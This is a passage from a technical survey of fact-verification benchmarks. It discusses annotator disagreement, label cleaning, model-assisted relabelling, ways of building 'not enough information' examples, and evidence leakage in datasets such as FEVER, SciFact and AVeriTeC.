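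Carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement in AmbiFC. The researchers reviewed more than 12,000 annotation tasks and found that workers had broken the guidelines in 3.2% of them, not counting differences of opinion. The disagreement also makes the kappa of 0.92 for identical evidence in FEVEROUS less reassuring, since AmbiFC gave everyone the same text whether or not they would agree. This comparison is rough because the two datasets have different claims and instructions.

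Many of the claims are difficult because search queries leave out context. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the UK and false in the US, so the verdict depends on which country a section covers. About 15% of claims had both a section that supported them and a section that refuted them. If a benchmark stored a single verdict for such a claim, that verdict would depend on which section the annotators happened to read.

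Thorne, Glockner and colleagues chose one label per section with a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable annotators, and dropped the 5% of cases with the least certain result. This is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but when two careful readers differ, the method still picks one of their labels, and someone who sees only the final label can't tell that they disagreed.

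### Cleaning 14 benchmarks

Disputed and mistaken labels can change which verifier appears to be best. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each with a document and a statement to check against it. They looked for bad labels in three steps:

1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example. The researchers kept the 40% for which at least one model disagreed with the stored label.
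2. Three automatic judges, all using a smaller language model, examined the reasoning behind the verdicts. One checked that it covered the whole statement, one that it led logically to the verdict, and one that each step was sound. Only examples that passed all three checks went forward, which left 344.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these examples and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

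The researchers found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 cases where the model was wrong. The two readers, who both worked on the paper, initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. A second round of review corrected some slips, but most of the ambiguous cases remained. The researchers sorted these by the main source of ambiguity.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Example of the problem |
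|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document does not |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | An important word has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H2O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives 1,000.3 and the statement gives 1,000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

An example can belong to more than one group. In one case, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for the same football club, Manchester United. A reader who follows English football would probably accept this, but one who doesn't could reasonably object that nothing in the document connects the two names.

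Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set called GrayFacts. They named the cleaned test ClearFacts. Before the cleaning, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact verification, ranked second of nine models with a macro-F1 of 73.4. Afterwards it ranked fifth, although its score rose to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 went from 0.7 points behind MiniCheck to 4.2 points ahead. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the result is a good reason to ignore small differences between verifiers on benchmarks that haven't been cleaned.

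Judged by the original labels on GrayFacts, o1 scored 9.4, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 and MiniCheck scored highest at 30.9, all worse than random guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently, but inconsistent labels should push scores towards chance, not far below it. The way the examples were selected is a more likely explanation. Each one was included because a capable language model had disagreed with its label and given plausible reasons, so other capable models will tend to disagree with it too.

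The same effect may explain part of MiniCheck's fall. The cleaning corrected labels that conflicted with general-purpose models' predictions, but not labels that conflicted only with MiniCheck's. The researchers kept the four filtering models out of the ranking to avoid this kind of bias, but o1 is closely related to o3-mini. The individual corrections are probably sound, since two people had to agree on each one, but the filtering models determined which labels were reviewed.

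### What the filter misses

Nobody reviewed the roughly 60% of examples where all four models agreed with the label, and the automatic judges discarded about 350 more before any person saw them. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain among these unreviewed examples. They also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous examples to the original benchmarks, partly because an earlier step had already removed about 42% of the statements as unverifiable or ambiguous.

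People could check the filter inexpensively by reading a random sample of the examples it passed. The errors they found would give a rough estimate of how many the filter had missed. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well models identify the intended meaning of a word, cites a precedent from 2020 in which annotators re-examined the examples from another benchmark that were hardest for models, along with a control sample.

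A filter like this may miss errors. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues report that in about one in ten of the disagreements between the two models that labelled *Peerify*, neither model was right. If two models can be wrong about the same claim in different ways, they can presumably also be wrong in the same way, which would leave no disagreement to settle.

*Verifying the Verifiers* also cannot detect errors between "refuted" and NEI. Its task has only two labels, "attributable" and "not attributable", and the second covers both statements that the document contradicts and statements that it leaves open. If a benchmark labels a statement "refuted" when the document never mentions it, the label still counts as correct. The 117 wrong labels are therefore all errors between "supported" and the other labels. In AmbiFC, more than 10,000 of the disagreements were between "refuted" and "neutral",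 so this study may have missed many errors of that kind.

### Letting a verifier challenge the label

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) treat every label as provisional. Their claims come from long research reports written by AI agents, where checking one sentence can take hours. To test how well specialists could label such claims, they first recruited PhD students who had published in the field and had them check reports that answered the students' own research questions. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the students had to pass them to receive full pay. They labeled 60.8% of these test claims correctly.

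The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims. In one, they swapped the papers behind two findings. In another, they changed "one ARG [antibiotic resistance gene] per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300. A specialist who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors. They might do better on ordinary claims, since most of those are supported and a reader who trusts the report too much will be right about the supported ones.

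Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A new verifier, the challenger, checks every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the stored label, it submits its verdict with evidence and an explanation.
3. An auditor compares this with the explanation stored alongside the label, and accepts the change if the challenger has the better case.
4. The benchmark publishes the accepted changes as a new version, and the challenger receives a score against that version.

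The specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round and 90.9% after the third. In the first round, the challenger was right and the specialist wrong on 28% of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected four-fifths of these. On 16%, the specialist was right and the challenger wrong, and the specialists changed to a wrong label about one time in six. Both were wrong on another 11%, and the specialists corrected none of these. Like the filter in *Verifying the Verifiers*, the procedure reopens a label only when a model disagrees with it.

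Revisable labels are most useful when new evidence has appeared. Huang and colleagues also tested their verifier on SciFact, a 2020 dataset of scientific claims, and examined the cases where it disagreed with the gold label. In one case, the claim was that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. SciFact labels the claim as supported, based on a study that found no increase. The verifier labeled it "refuted", citing newer research with longer follow-up that found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease.

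But the label may not need to change. The newer research covers a wider range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so a careful reader might deny that it contradicts a claim about serious events. SciFact also labels each claim against a particular abstract, and that abstract still supports the claim. The old label becomes misleading only when someone uses it to score a verifier that uses the later studies. A benchmark can keep both verdicts by storing the evidence and its date with each label.

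### When models revise their own test

If models propose every change to a benchmark, its labels may gradually come to reflect the models' judgments. A high score would then show that a verifier resembles the models that revised the test. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) shows how this could happen. The researchers gave three language models newly retrieved evidence for existing benchmark claims, and flagged a claim whenever all three models contradicted its label. They flagged 57 of 500 claims in AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, and 73 and 245 examples in two other datasets. They concluded that the stored evidence in all these cases was out of date or lacked context, and planned to run their tests with and without the flagged examples.

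One flagged claim is that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks were not effective in protecting the public from the coronavirus. AVeriTeC labels it as true. According to the newer evidence, the Surgeon General discouraged the public from wearing masks in early 2020, and officials later reversed the advice. All three models answered "false", but the reversal does not change what the Surgeon General said earlier, so the old label looks better than the new verdict. Three people who reviewed 100 of the flagged cases largely agreed that the newer evidence was better, but models can still misread it.

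Eldifrawi and colleagues also run their fact-checking system on these three models. Removing claims where all three reject the label therefore removes claims that the system would probably get wrong, so its score would rise even if all those labels were correct.

Huang and colleagues recognise the danger, since they plan to let AI agents do most of the auditing in future, and they propose several safeguards. A challenger can trigger an audit only if it does better than the current benchmark on the hidden claims, and the maintainers monitor accuracy on those claims for decline. Specialists re-check the benchmark once changes exceed 5% of its verdicts, or about 47 of its 944 claims. Every version stays available with a list of changes, and researchers who compare verifiers should use the same version for all of them.

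Keeping old versions is probably the most valuable of these. It lets anyone measure how much of a verifier's improvement came from changes to the labels, though it does not prevent drift. The hidden claims offer less protection than they seem to, because each needs an answer that is beyond dispute. They can reveal that the auditors have started to miss clear errors, but not that the auditors have adopted the models' labels for contested cases like the one about ADHD medication.

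When the DeepFact specialists returned to their labels after about a month, they were 92.7% consistent with their earlier decisions, but they could see all the agents' verdicts and explanations. A fairer test would show them only the claims and evidence. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study of machine translation, gave reviewers earlier lists of errors to correct, with some false errors added. The median share of false errors that reviewers left unchanged was 8.8% for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German. A fairer test would also include some claims on which the models and the benchmark already agree, because a review limited to disagreements can raise a verifier's score but never lower it. On SciFact, such a review raised the estimated accuracy of the DeepFact verifier from 84.6% to 94.7%.

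## How benchmarks build examples of insufficient evidence

Even a correctly labeled NEI claim has no gold evidence, so benchmark designers have to choose what to give the verifier with it. Their choices range from an empty field to a passage that almost settles the claim. A verifier that does very well on one kind of insufficient evidence can fail completely on another.

### Five kinds of insufficient evidence

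Qiu and colleagues classify the main ways to build examples of insufficient evidence. The table applies five of them to the invented claim that Tolland Bridge closed to all traffic on 12 May. The last row uses a different claim because it requires one that rests on two facts.

| Construction | Example of the evidence | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | "No evidence available." | Recognise the fixed text |
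| Random passage | "Emperor penguins lay a single egg each year." | Notice the change of topic |
| Near-miss | April council minutes: members voted to close Tolland Bridge, date to follow | None that is obvious, and the shared words suggest "supported" |
| Cited passage that is not the rationale | A sentence from the article that the claim cites: "Tolland Bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day." | Length or position in the article |
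| Missing link | For the claim "The bridge that Ada Moss designed closed on 12 May": the road log, but not the page that names the designer | Notice that a name is missing |

The rationale is the set of sentences that annotators marked as deciding a claim. A cited passage outside the rationale comes from the right document but does not include those sentences. For example, one claim in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, is that removing a chemical mark called H3K9me3 makes a human cloning technique more efficient. The evidence given for it comes from the same document as the rationale, but reports only that faulty reprogramming can cause defects in cloned embryos.

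Near-misses usually come from a search engine. Qiu and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and then tried to filter out passages that decided the claim. Placeholders and random passages are much easier to produce because nobody has to check whether they happen to settle the claim. They also reflect real searches, which sometimes return nothing or something irrelevant. But a verifier can handle both without comparing the evidence with the claim in any detail.

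Some systems depend on insufficient evidence being easy to spot. *AMREx* (2024) scores how strongly each piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, averages the scores and labels the claim NEI if the average falls in the middle. It assumes that insufficient evidence resembles the claim less closely than supporting evidence does, without strongly contradicting it. This is true of the penguin sentence but not of the council minutes. The paper tests the system on a modified version of FEVER that adds evidence for the NEI claims.

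### FEVER's early warning

Thorne and colleagues met this problem when they built the first system for FEVER in 2018. They needed examples of insufficient evidence to train their classifier, so they tried using either a sentence drawn at random from all of Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that their search ranked closest to the claim. They trained a "decomposable attention" model, which matches up the words of the claim and the evidence, once with each kind of sentence.

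| Test | Trained with random sentences | Trained with nearest-page sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied evidence | 88.00% | 80.82% |
| Full pipeline, label only | 50.37% | 52.09% |
| Full pipeline, correct evidence required | 23.53% | 32.57% |

In the first test, the model received gold sentences for supported and refuted claims. The NEI claims had no gold sentences, so they presumably came with the same kind of substitute as in training. If so, the model trained with random sentences did better largely because its test was easier, since it only had to detect that a sentence was unrelated to the claim.

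In the full pipeline, the system searched Wikipedia itself and usually retrieved sentences about a claim's subject, even when the claim was NEI. The model trained with random sentences had not learned to label such evidence NEI. Thorne and colleagues examined its errors and found that it often answered "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence was related to the claim but uninformative.

The gap between the two models is less than two points when only the label counts, but nine points when the system must also return the correct evidence. The gap probably widens because the benchmark requires no evidence for an NEI verdict. The search found complete evidence for only 44% of the supported and refuted claims, so a model that rarely answered NEI gave many verdicts that could not count even if the label was right. Requiring evidence lowered the score of the model trained with random sentences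 by 27 points and that of the other model by 20.

The reversal also depends on the model. When correct evidence was required, Thorne and colleagues' simpler classifier, which used word frequencies, scored 19.42% with random sentences and 19.04% with nearest-page sentences. Both models are now obsolete, but a developer who had tested the better one only with supplied evidence would have chosen its worse version.

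### Removing part of the evidence

Designers can also remove information from sufficient evidence. The advantage is that the remaining text is still about the claim and usually shares most of its words. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* to test whether verifiers detect when important information is missing.

"Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence" takes supported and refuted claims from FEVER and two other Wikipedia-based datasets, VitaminC and HoVer. Each HoVer claim needs two to four sentences from different articles. A program removes either a whole sentence from the evidence or an optional phrase, such as a date, a number, an adjective or a subordinate clause, so that the rest remains grammatical. For example, one claim gives the release date of the film *Colombiana* as 1 October 2001, and the evidence gives it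 as 1 October 2011. Without the year, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

The researchers tested three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, using only claims that all three had labelled correctly with the full evidence. They selected 3,000 shortened examples in three equal groups: those where all the models classified the evidence as still sufficient, those where all classified it as insufficient, and those where their classifications differed. Three crowd workers judged each example without using outside knowledge. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.81), probably because their question was narrower than the one FEVER's annotators answered and they did not have to search for anything.

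When all three models found the evidence insufficient, people agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. In another 1,000 cases, all three models found the evidence still sufficient, but people mostly judged that important information was missing in 430 of them. These are the serious failures, because a majority vote among the models would have missed them all. The researchers fixed the size of each group in advance, so these counts do not show how often the models fail overall.

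When all three models classified the remaining evidence as sufficient, people disagreed in 69% of the examples with a missing sentence and 26% of those with a missing phrase. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that combining several sentences is harder for the models. Another likely reason is that a whole sentence of gold evidence usually matters to the claim, while many phrases are irrelevant to it. A model whose answer stays the same after the removal will therefore be wrong more often when a sentence is missing.

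The models detected 63% of the cases in which a missing date mattered, but only 21% of those in which a missing adverb did. In one example, the claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still shows that Rutowski revised the screenplay, but not how much. A verifier that looks for matching names and events will miss this.

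Atanasova and colleagues then added three kinds of example to the training data:

- evidence with something removed, labelled NEI if the two other models found it insufficient
- the full evidence followed by a distracting sentence from the same document, with the original label
- the distracting sentence alone, labelled NEI

HoVer has only the labels "supported" and "not supported", so "not supported" replaced NEI. BERT's macro-F1 on the shortened HoVer examples rose from 58 to 75, but its score on HoVer's ordinary test rose only from 80.8 to 81.9. The ordinary test therefore barely reflected a large improvement in noticing missing evidence. However, some of that improvement may be specific to this kind of example, because the same program removed text from the training and test evidence.

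Another experiment paired each claim with evidence written for a different claim, choosing the one with the most words in common. Before the extra training, the models trained on FEVER correctly answered NEI for 82% to 85% of these pairs. This seems to be an easier test than removing part of the evidence, since two passages can share several words and still obviously be about different things. However, the researchers caution that the scores are not directly comparable.

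Aly and colleagues also removed evidence to make training examples for FEVEROUS, where only 3% of the training claims were NEI. They took claims whose evidence included both sentences and table cells, and deleted a sentence or a whole table. With these examples, their model's F1 for NEI rose from 0.09 to 0.34, while its scores for the other two labels fell by only 0.01 each. An F1 of 0.34 is still poor, but the test used passages that people had recorded for real NEI claims, so the training carried over to a different kind of evidence.

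Unlike Atanasova and colleagues, the FEVEROUS team did not report checking whether the evidence they deleted to create new NEI examples was needed to decide the claim. FEVEROUS annotators sometimes recorded more evidence than necessary. When two annotators labelled the same claim, one's evidence was a proper subset of the other's for 27% of claims. Some of the new NEI examples therefore probably still contained enough evidence to decide the claim.

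### Training on one construction and testing on another

Qiu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using a procedure they call NEI-CAP. They built five versions of SciFact that differ only in the evidence for NEI claims. Four used, respectively, placeholders, random passages, near-misses, and cited passages that were not the rationale. The fifth, which they call "position-biased", used sentences that did not decide the claim and came from predictable places in a document. Each version's test set had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI claims, and no claim appeared in both training and test data.

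They trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, separately on each version and tested each trained model on all five. The table gives the F1 for NEI, averaged over several training runs.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near-miss | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
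| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT on placeholders, five times each. All three models scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on near-misses and cited passages. None of the 15 resulting verifiers ever answered NEI on the near-miss or cited tests. DeBERTa gave a supported or refuted verdict even when the evidence was unrelated to the claim.

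Evidence length probably explains the 0.947 in the first row, which looks like an exception. The paper's statistics imply that position-biased evidence averaged about 22 tokens, compared with about 265 for the evidence on supported and refuted claims. A placeholder has two tokens, so the verifier may have learned to label short evidence NEI. That rule would not have helped with random passages, which averaged 182 tokens, or near-misses, which averaged about 225.

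In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues paired 114 claims with non-deciding sentences from the same document as the gold evidence, and had people confirm that these were insufficient. DeBERTa, trained only on placeholders, labelled 89.8% of them NEI. Length probably also explains this surprising result, since the sentences averaged 24 tokens. RoBERTa and SciBERT, trained on position-biased evidence, labelled all 114 NEI, but when given the gold evidence for the same claims, they gave the correct supported or refuted verdict less than 1% of the time.

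Verifiers trained on near-misses or cited passages scored more consistently across the table, though never very well. They scored around 0.7 on placeholders but may still have recognised them, because F1 also falls when a verifier answers NEI to claims that the evidence does decide. Despite the high scores in the upper rows, DeBERTa's average F1 for "supported" and "refuted" was only about 0.53 when it was trained and tested on placeholders. A verifier that recognised the placeholders and answered "supported" to everything else would have averaged 0.40. These models had barely learned to verify scientific claims, so their failure on near-misses is weak evidence of how more capable models would perform.

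### The cases that people checked

A near-miss from a search engine may actually settle the claim, so Qiu and colleagues had two people read 250 of the near-miss and cited examples. They found that 10.8% were mislabeled. Slightly more than half of those supported the claim, and the rest refuted it. A verifier that reads such an example correctly is marked wrong on the unchecked tests, so even a perfect verifier would probably reach only about 90% recall.

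Of the 223 examples whose evidence really was insufficient, 195 had evidence close enough to the claim to count as hard. Of these, 54 were in the test set. All 54 are labeled "not enough information" (NEI), so the relevant score is recall.

| DeBERTa trained on | Recall | Wrongly "supported" | Wrongly "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | 0.691 | 0.142 | 0.167 |
| Cited | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.247 |
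| Random | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.210 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.130 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.093 |

The earlier collapse also occurs on cases that people have checked, so wrong labels cannot explain it. Although the sample is small, a score of 0 out of 54 would be very unlikely if the true recall were above about 7%. The sample is much less useful for comparing verifiers whose scores are close, such as the first two in the table.

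Qiu and colleagues' description of the failure after placeholder training as "high-confidence misclassification" is only half right. The verifier was confident that the evidence was sufficient, giving NEI an average probability of 0.013. But it gave "supported" an average probability of only 0.54, against 0.45 for "refuted", even though it answered "supported" for 87% of the cases. In most of them, it must have been close to undecided about which way the evidence pointed. Letting the verifier abstain whenever its top two labels were this close might catch many of these errors, but would probably also discard some correct verdicts.

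### Mixing the constructions

Training on several kinds of insufficient evidence helps if some of them are hard. DeBERTa's recall on the 54 checked cases was 0.178 after training on a mixture of placeholders, random passages and position-biased sentences, 0.770 after training on a mixture of near-misses and cited passages, and 0.915 after training on all five kinds.

Surprisingly, adding easy examples to hard ones improved recall on hard cases, possibly because the larger mixture contained more training examples. When Qiu and colleagues kept the number of examples the same in a later experiment on a larger model, the mixture of all five did slightly worse on these cases than the hard mixture (0.856 against 0.900). With 54 cases, a difference that small could easily be chance, but the result suggests that variety alone did not cause the earlier gain.

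Even when DeBERTa was trained on all five constructions, its F1 for NEI was about 0.90 on each of the three easy ones and 0.80 on near-misses and cited passages. A single average would therefore depend on how many examples of each construction the test contained, so Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each.

### A larger model loses what it could already do

The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is an open instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. With only a prompt and no special training, it correctly identified 52 of the 54 checked hard cases, a recall of 0.963.

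This overstates the model's ability because the model answered NEI too often. Across the five versions of the SciFact test, it labelled 45.3% of claims NEI, when the correct share was 34.5%, and 9.3% "refuted", when the correct share was 22.6%. Its scores imply that, in a typical version, it correctly identified about 58 of the 61 NEI claims but also gave that label to about 22 of the other 116 claims. The 54 checked cases can't be used to detect this error, since a verifier that always answered NEI would score 1.000 on them.

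Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 831 examples, 294 of them NEI. They made three training sets with the same claims, changing only the evidence for the NEI claims, and ran the training five times on each set.

| Qwen2.5-7B | NEI F1, placeholders | NEI F1, near-miss and cited | Recall on the 54 cases | F1 for "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
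| Trained on placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Trained on near-miss and cited | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Trained on all five | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

After Qwen was trained on placeholders, its recall on the checked cases fell from 0.963 to 0.011, about 3 correct answers in 270 attempts. This is more worrying than the failure of the smaller models, which may never have been able to recognise a near-miss, because Qwen could do so before it was trained on a few hundred badly chosen examples. A developer who tested only with placeholders would have missed the problem, because the scores for both NEI and "refuted" went up.

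The other two training sets clearly helped overall, although recall on the checked cases fell slightly, probably because the model no longer answered NEI so readily. With all five kinds of evidence, the model answered NEI for 34.3% of claims, almost exactly the correct share, and got much better at recognising refuted claims.

### When nobody has trained the model

A more recent experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues shows that related evidence can also mislead a model that has not been fine-tuned on examples built in a particular way. They tested the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on 65 NEI claims from FEVER and its adversarial successor, FEVER 2.0. In the run with small stores of passages, the store held only passages about other subjects for 39 of the claims, and the model got one of these claims wrong. For the other 26, the store contained the gold evidence for a closely related claim, and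 the model got 15 wrong.

These two groups closely resemble random passages and near-misses, although the researchers did not set out to compare ways of constructing examples. When the same system searched all of Wikipedia, it judged 14 of the 65 claims correctly, down from 49. In nearly all the errors, it labeled the claim supported or refuted. Thorne and colleagues had seen the same pattern eight years earlier.

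Some of these verdicts may have been right, since FEVER's annotators read only opening sections and followed a strict rule for "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues also used all 65 claims while developing their system, so the exact figures are less reliable. The difference between 1 in 39 and 15 in 26 is still too large to ignore.

These results are harder to reconcile with Qwen2.5-7B's recall of 0.963 on hard scientific cases. The two experiments used different models, prompts and claims, and nobody checked whether the evidence for the 26 related claims was insufficient. A tendency to answer NEI too often would also have helped the older model in one experiment, while the newer model may answer it too rarely.

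### How widely the results apply

Almost all the detailed evidence in NEI-CAP comes from SciFact. Qiu and colleagues ran smaller tests on FEVER and HoVer, and a classifier trained on placeholders again scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on harder evidence. But the FEVER classifier was a simple word-frequency model, which would not be expected to do much better.

The HoVer test is more informative because it used missing links. One claim is that Brett Herron's team competes in two rugby competitions, the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. Checking this requires evidence of which team Herron plays for and where that team competes. With one of these facts missing, the model trained on placeholders gave "supported" a probability of 0.981. A model trained on evidence with missing links scored 0.835 on such cases and 0.973 on placeholders, so training on the harder kind again carried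 over to the easier one. No one checked these examples, so some may still be decidable, for instance because one remaining fact is enough to refute the claim.

The experiments also cover few models. Three of the four in the main tests were small classifiers, and the fourth was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Qiu and colleagues had also planned to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, but left it out because its answers depended too much on the order in which the prompt listed the labels. Much larger models may be harder to damage with a few hundred examples, but we can't tell from these experiments.

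It is also unclear which kinds of near-miss cause the most trouble. The two people who checked the near-misses sorted them into types, such as evidence that covers only the broad topic and evidence that settles part of the claim, but they chose the same type only 54.9% of the time (kappa 0.363). They agreed 93.0% of the time on whether an example was hard at all, so the set of hard cases is reasonably sound, but a score for each type would not mean much.

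Qiu and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's examples of insufficient evidence should match the kinds its search engine tends to return, and should always include at least one hard kind that people have checked. For example, a system that checks claims about local road closures will mostly find council minutes, old notices and reports about other roads. Testing it on examples with empty evidence fields would show almost nothing about how it handles such documents.

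## What a test assumes when it supplies the deciding evidence

A test that supplies gold evidence for supported and refuted claims assumes that evidence deciding the claim exists, that it existed before anyone checked the claim, and that a system could have found it. These assumptions are fairly safe for FEVER, because its annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, but much less safe for rumours.

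Suppose a post on 12 May claims that Tolland Bridge has closed because inspectors found a crack in it. Nobody has published a denial, because nobody had a reason to. On 14 May a local newspaper phones the council and reports that the rumour is false. A benchmark that stores this report as gold evidence can test whether a verifier reaches the right verdict from it, but no system could have found the report on 12 May.

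### What it took to refute the shark claim

Glockner and colleagues compare the rumour that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine with FEVER's false claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network. A page describing Telemundo as a Spanish-language network contradicts the FEVER claim, no matter who made the claim or why. They call evidence that makes it impossible for a claim to be true global counter-evidence.

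No such page existed for the sharks. Fact-checkers had to work out that people believed the rumour because they thought the vaccines contained squalene, which is harvested from sharks. A list of vaccine ingredients shows that this premise is false. But the list doesn't mention sharks, so a system that retrieved it could not identify it as relevant without the reasoning behind the claim.

Another false claim, that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022, came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation does not mention spying, so it counts against the claim only if the reader knows that the claimant was relying on it. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge a source guarantee. A system that searches with only the words of the claim can identify the legislation as relevant only if it already has the information that the claim misreads it.

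To see how common this is, they studied 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved scams or required examining an image, and recorded the main way fact-checkers had refuted each of the other 75.

| Main ground for refuting the claim | Claims | Depends on the claimant's source? |
|---|---|---|
| Global counter-evidence | 20 | No |
| The claimant's source or reasoning does not support the claim | 35 | Yes |
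| The claimant's source is not credible, e.g. satire | 14 | Yes |
| No trusted evidence supports the claim | 5 | No |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | No |

About two-thirds of the refutations (49 of 75) depended on the claimant's source. Only 20 used the kind of evidence that verification benchmarks normally assume.

This probably understates how many of the claims could be refuted with global counter-evidence, because a fact-checker who traces a story to a satirical website can stop there, even if an official record also contradicts it. An AI agent that can search for the original post may also be able to find the claimant's source, which systems in 2022 generally did not try to do. Still, when a test supplies a list of vaccine ingredients, the hardest part of checking the shark claim is already done.

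### Evidence that came from the fact-check

Glockner and colleagues then surveyed 16 datasets to see whether their evidence was sufficient and "unleaked", meaning free of information that only existed after someone had verified the claim. Six contained no real misinformation. Their creators had altered true claims or reworded search queries, which nearly guarantees that counter-evidence exists. Of the ten with real misinformation, two had sufficient but leaked evidence, five had unleaked but insufficient evidence, and three had evidence that was both leaked and insufficient.

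One of the five used passages from documents that Snopes had cited. Annotators found that 45.5% of the passages neither supported nor refuted the claim. This can happen because a document that disproves the claimant's reasoning may have little to do with the claim itself.

The researchers examined leaks most closely in MultiFC, a large dataset with evidence from Google searches. A program flagged a claim if any of its search results came from a fact-checking site or discussed whether the claim was true. It flagged about 70% of the false or misleading claims. When the researchers read samples of these claims, they confirmed a leak for 97 of 100 flagged claims and found one for 32 of 100 unflagged claims. These figures imply that about 77% of the false or misleading claims had leaked evidence. Only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims had any refuting evidence from before the fact-check. A few others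 had genuine supporting evidence, because the claims had since come true.

Glockner and colleagues trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the search results without seeing the claims. It was right about 59% of the time on claims with leaked evidence and 23% on the others. Adding the claims raised overall accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.9%. The model had mostly learned to recognise a fact-checker's conclusion. BERT is obsolete, but a stronger model would copy a verdict from its evidence even more easily.

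### How AVeriTeC responded

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, set out to fix both problems. Their dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and its annotators worked in several stages:

1. One annotator extracts a claim from a fact-checking article and adds any missing context, such as which country it is about.
2. Another writes questions that would help to check the claim, answers them from the web and chooses a verdict. This person can follow the article's links and use a search bar restricted to pages from before the claim, but cannot cite the article itself.
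3. Someone who has not seen the article reads only the claim, questions and answers, and chooses a verdict.
4. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat stages 2 and 3. If theirs differ too, the team discards the claim.

Stage 3 directly tests whether the evidence is sufficient, because someone who relies on information from the article that is missing from the answers will usually disagree with someone who hasn't read the article.

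The paper's kappa of 0.619 for verdicts comes from an exercise separate from stage 3. A second group wrote new questions and found their own answers for 100 finished claims. The formula assumes that with four labels, verdicts would agree by chance 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.619 means that they matched for about 71 claims. A more common formula gives 0.503. The second group therefore reached a different verdict on roughly 29 claims that had already passed the blind check. Some of the group probably found different evidence. The blind check cannot detect such differences because both of its annotators use the same answers.

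### The claims that never reach the test

Discarding disputed claims makes the remaining labels more reliable but the test less like real fact-checking. About 27% of the claims in the finished dataset had failed the blind check once. If claims passed at the same rate in both rounds, about 37% failed each round, and the team discarded the 14% or so that failed both. The discarded share was probably higher, since claims that fail once tend to be harder.

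Many of the discarded claims were probably ones where one annotator thought the evidence was enough and the other did not, which was by far the most common kind of disagreement in AmbiFC. These claims would also best test whether a verifier abstains when it should. An NEI claim stays in the dataset only if both the person who searched and the person who read the answers considered the evidence insufficient, so the remaining NEI claims are likely to be the clearer ones.

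The organisers later collected new test sets for two competitions, with 1,215 claims described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and another 1,000 in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025).

| Test set | Claims | NEI share | NEI claims (approx.) |
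|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2023) | 1,000 | 6.2% | 62 |
| Added in 2024 | 1,215 | 12.1% | 147 |
| Added in 2025 | 1,000 | 4.2% | 42 |

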